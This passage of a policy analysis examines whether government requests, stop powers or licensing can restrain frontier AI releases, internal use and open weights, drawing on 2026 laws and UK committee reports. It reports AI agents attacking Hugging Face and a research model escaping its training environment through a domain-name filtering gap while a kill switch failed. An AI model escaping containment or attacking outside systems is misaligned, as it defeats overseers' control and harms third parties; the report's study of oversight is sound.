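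Some members of Congress shared the companies' complaint. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler acknowledged that BIS had sent the Anthropic letter without the review by other departments that licence applications normally get, but said none was required. He expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases but doubted that more regulation meant more security. Developers had to deal with several authorities at once, including the FTC, which subpoenaed both companies in October.

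## Whether informal pressure could scale to frontier AI

OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 shows that a request can delay one launch by one willing company. For requests to restrain frontier AI more widely, the authority making them must know what the company is doing, judge how dangerous it is, act before the harm becomes irreversible, have leverage over the company, and make refusing worse for the company than delaying.

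A public launch meets these conditions best. But companies also use their strongest models internally before release, and some developers publish model weights that anyone can download and run.

| Condition | Public launch | Use inside the company | Release of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the activity | Usually | Only if the company, its staff or a victim reports it | Often only on the day of release |
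| Judge the risk | Partly, with early access | Poorly, as the model keeps changing | Partly, but others can alter the model |
| Act in time | Often | Rarely | Only before release |
| Reach the company | Yes, if it wants local customers | Mainly in its home country | Mainly in its home country |
| Make refusal cost more | Sometimes | Rarely | Only before release |

### Testing the conditions

Regulators can miss a model that a company uses only internally, because the company doesn't have to announce it as it would a product for sale. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If so, a regulator had little chance of noticing first. Outside evaluators help only if companies let them publish what they find. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne complains to the prime minister that Anthropic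 redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for the redactions, but outsiders cannot check them.

Judging the risk is hard even with full access. AISI told the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Testers can examine a finished model before launch, but a model in training changes constantly, so a test result may soon be out of date. With open weights, testers also have to consider what other people will do with the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

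A company can reverse a launch quickly, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. But the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days by California's account, too short a time for any regulator to investigate and write a letter. For models used internally, a regulator would do better to ask in advance for systems that shut a model down automatically. With open weights, it has to ask before publication, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people hold.

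A government's influence over an AI developer depends on where the developer is based and what it wants. OpenAI obeyed the Italian order in 2023 partly because it wanted European customers. A foreign government lacks that leverage over what a company does inside its own offices in California. It has even less influence over a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, which posts its weights online.

The last condition is the decision rule from earlier, and the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover allows a rough calculation. That fine equals about 11 days of a company's sales (0.03 × 365). If a new model would raise turnover by 20%, each day of delay costs the company a fifth of a day's current sales, so a fine it is certain to receive outweighs a delay of up to about 55 days. If the company thinks the chance of a fine is only one in four, the limit falls to about 14 days, roughly the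 length of the GPT-5.6 delay. A fine alone could therefore support a request for a short postponement, but not for a halt of several months.

Stopping internal use may cost a developer more than delaying a launch, because the model may be helping to build its successor. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

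### The case for asking

Officials can make a request long before a legislature can pass a law. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. By October 2026 the government had not introduced it. By comparison, OpenAI opened its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 two days after Altman told staff what the government wanted.

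A request can also address a danger that nobody foresaw when Parliament or Congress last wrote a law. Officials worried about hacking in June 2026 and about agents escaping from tests by September, and they could have asked for a different precaution each time.

Frontier AI also has few developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies. The common elements include commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has suitable safeguards. An official can therefore ask a company to keep a promise it has already made, which is easier to accept than a new demand.

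Developers also have reasons to want good relations with governments, since they sell to them and hope to influence future rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to Altman within days, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He told MPs that some in the industry had said intervention was needed. A chief executive who privately wants to slow down may even welcome a request to do so, because it provides a reason for the delay to give investors.

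### Where goodwill runs out

Competition can defeat this goodwill. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Officials could ask every leading developer to wait at the same time, but a single refusal might undo the agreement. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 33% (0.8⁵). The real chance could be higher, because each company would be more willing to wait if it believed the others were waiting. But that belief is fragile, since no company can easily confirm that a rival has stopped training.

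Requests may also make risks harder to see. If a launch attracts government attention, a developer can keep a strong model to itself and use it to build the next one. This protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but not from a model that escapes.

A developer's goodwill towards one government can conflict with its goodwill towards another, as AISI found when it lost early access to US models for 17 days. Requests are also least likely to succeed when they would make the most difference. A developer is most likely to refuse when it thinks the government has misjudged the danger, and if it agreed about the risk, it might well have stopped without being asked.

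### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Byrne, addresses this problem in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praises AISI's testing but notes that the institute "is not a regulator". In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company assess a model differently.

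The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. Three of them concern the powers that would matter most after a refused request.

| Gap | UK position in late 2026 | What the prime minister proposed on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AISI tests what developers choose to share | Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on frontier developers | Developers should be open and report incidents quickly |
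| Power to halt deployment | No power designed for frontier models | People should be able to step in when AI goes wrong |

Other gaps match the harder situations described above: weak controls on internal use and training, no requirement to show that a model is safe before release, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also wants the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable. Without such a definition, an official asking for a halt can rely only on personal judgment, which the company can dispute.

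The committee doesn't think one law would be enough, so it suggests combining targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It argues that growth depends on safety because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. It uses OECD estimates to put the potential gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, but those estimates concern productivity and do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

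Other parliamentarians had raised similar concerns. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as patchy, with no single body coordinating AI regulation. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter in which Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack.

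The government had published no formal response to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. In September Narayan (2026) had told Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham came closest to replying when he set out his principles to a committee of MPs twelve days after the report appeared. Byrne told him that these principles echoed many of the report's own.

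Burnham's principles overlap with the committee's on transparency and independent checks, but he announced no new duty on developers and no power to halt a model. He was answering a report about the limits of voluntary cooperation, but in effect he requested more of it by asking companies to be open and offering them AISI's help with evaluations.

The UK holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. An agreement that included the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, which a British statute could not do alone, but it would restrain them only if those countries enforced it.

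The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations that provide essential services to report serious attacks on those services within 24 hours. Officials would then learn about some of the damage an escaped model had done, but the bill does not fill the gap the committee identified, because it would not require the developer whose model caused the attack to report it.

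### Which laws can stop a model

The European Commission has the broadest purpose-built power, and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. BCLP's *EMEA Data Privacy, Digital Regulation & AI* (2026) notes that amendments to the AI Act took effect six days earlier and postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change the August start date for general-purpose models.

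The Act allows the Commission to move from talks to compulsion much as the enforcement pyramid recommends. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers promises about serious risks, it can make them binding. If that fails, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Act calls this last step a "request", but it is formal enforcement because a developer that ignores it can be fined.

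The Act does little to cover internal use, because its main duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market and mostly exclude earlier research and testing. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches a set amount of training computation. That may alert officials before launch, but it does not let them supervise every experiment. The Act also includes a power to withdraw models, but using it would not retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

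The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It covers what happens inside the company better than the EU's law in one respect, because developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

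New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. As first passed, it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

| Law | Start of powers | Can it stop a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Yes, on the EU market |
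| California's frontier AI law | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No |
| US export controls | Already in use | In practice, as Anthropic's case showed |
| UK law | No frontier AI statute | No dedicated power |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes, so the fine is unlikely to decide whether it stops deploying a model. The law helps informal pressure mainly by giving officials information about incidents they might otherwise not know to ask about. To get a deployment halted, a state attorney general still has to persuade a court under more general law. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, but a judge has yet to rule.

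A possible shortcut in the UK is the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which, Rough reports, lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used these powers by October. Because the powers focus mainly on illegal content, they would be an uncertain basis for stopping a model over its ability to hack.

### What an outsider could have added to OpenAI's pauses

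OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training in 2026. It was already facing an FTC investigation and heavy criticism, but no regulator is publicly known to have asked for the halts, so they do not count as successes for informal pressure. They still show what a company will do on its own and what it might miss.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

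On 20 September, 33 days after that announcement, another research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the earlier security upgrades as insufficient.

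OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October, it announced that training and internal use had resumed under tighter controls, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had a central system that could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

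A regulator's request to stop on 20 September would have added little, since OpenAI stopped anyway. An earlier request might have helped, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July but did not announce its first pause until 18 August. A regulator could have asked it to suspend similar work in the meantime.

Outsiders could have contributed more to the decision to restart. After the August pause, OpenAI judged for itself whether its new security was good enough, and a model got past that security within weeks. A regulator could have asked OpenAI to let independent specialists attack the new environment before training resumed. The specialists would have known the system less well than OpenAI's engineers and might have missed the same gap, but they would have had no training schedule to protect. They could also have tested whether the kill switch worked.

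OpenAI later moved towards this idea. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard aspirational because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. A government could ask to see the document before training restarts, but it would need legal powers to require this.

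OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Several governments could also have reduced that disadvantage by asking all the leading developers to check their own test environments at the same time. The other developers might then have found similar gaps.

### Three ways to design the system

Governments could continue to rely on requests alone, back them with a legal power to stop a model, or require a licence before release. The AI Act comes close to the second option. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposes licensing for the most advanced models. Under that plan, developers would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit it.

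| | Requests alone | Requests with a power to stop | Licensing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | Officials | Officials | The developer |
| If the two sides disagree | The company decides | Officials can issue an order, and the company can challenge it | The company must wait |
| Companies that bear the cost | Those that agree | Those that officials approach | Every developer covered |
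| Public launch | Works with willing companies | Works if officials act early | Works, but delays safe models too |
| Internal use | Depends on disclosure | Depends on a duty to report | Unaffected, unless training also needs a licence |
| Open weights | Weak | Works only with advance notice | Strongest protection |

Requests alone take little effort and keep talks friendly, but they leave the final decision with the company that has the most to lose from a halt. The power to stop a deployment makes requests more persuasive even if officials seldom use it, as in the enforcement pyramid, and the company can appeal a formal order. A sensible version of this power would limit how long an emergency order lasts and require officials to publish their reasons, since they can also misjudge a risk.

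Licensing guards better against dangers that officials have not noticed, but it slows every model, including safe ones. If developers launch 20 frontier models a year and each licence takes 30 days, licensing causes 600 days of delay, compared with 45 if officials instead ask for a 15-day halt in three cases. If each day of delay costs €5 million, licensing costs about €2.8 billion more. The extra cost would be worthwhile if licensing reduced the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by at least 2.8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a reduction reliably, and people who disagree about licensing often disagree about its size.

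A licensing test that required developers to prove a model safe might also be impossible to pass, which could force regulators to refuse every major advance. Faisal quotes AISI's warning that "there is no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. A looser test, under which developers had to show only that the risk was acceptable, would first require the government to define acceptable risk, which the Commons committee says it has not done.

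Experts' preferences do not clearly favour one design. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on 27 possible measures. Three stood out: sharing incident and security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each was effective in all four areas of risk, though the survey did not measure results. These measures would strengthen any of the three designs, but a government that relies on requests alone cannot guarantee that companies will adopt them.

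The rules should depend on how a model is deployed. For an ordinary launch, a request backed by the power to stop it is the better choice, because the company can still withdraw or repair the model if officials notice a problem late. Releasing open weights should require a licence above some level of danger, because officials who wait to see what happens lose the chance to act. For internal use, compulsory incident reporting and outside checks on containment matter most, because without them officials would not know when to use their power.

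A licence for open weights would also have to apply in the countries where developers are based. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and suggested an international body to verify compliance. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. Unless they adopt similar rules, a developer in either country could publish weights that other countries had refused to license, and people in those countries could still download them.
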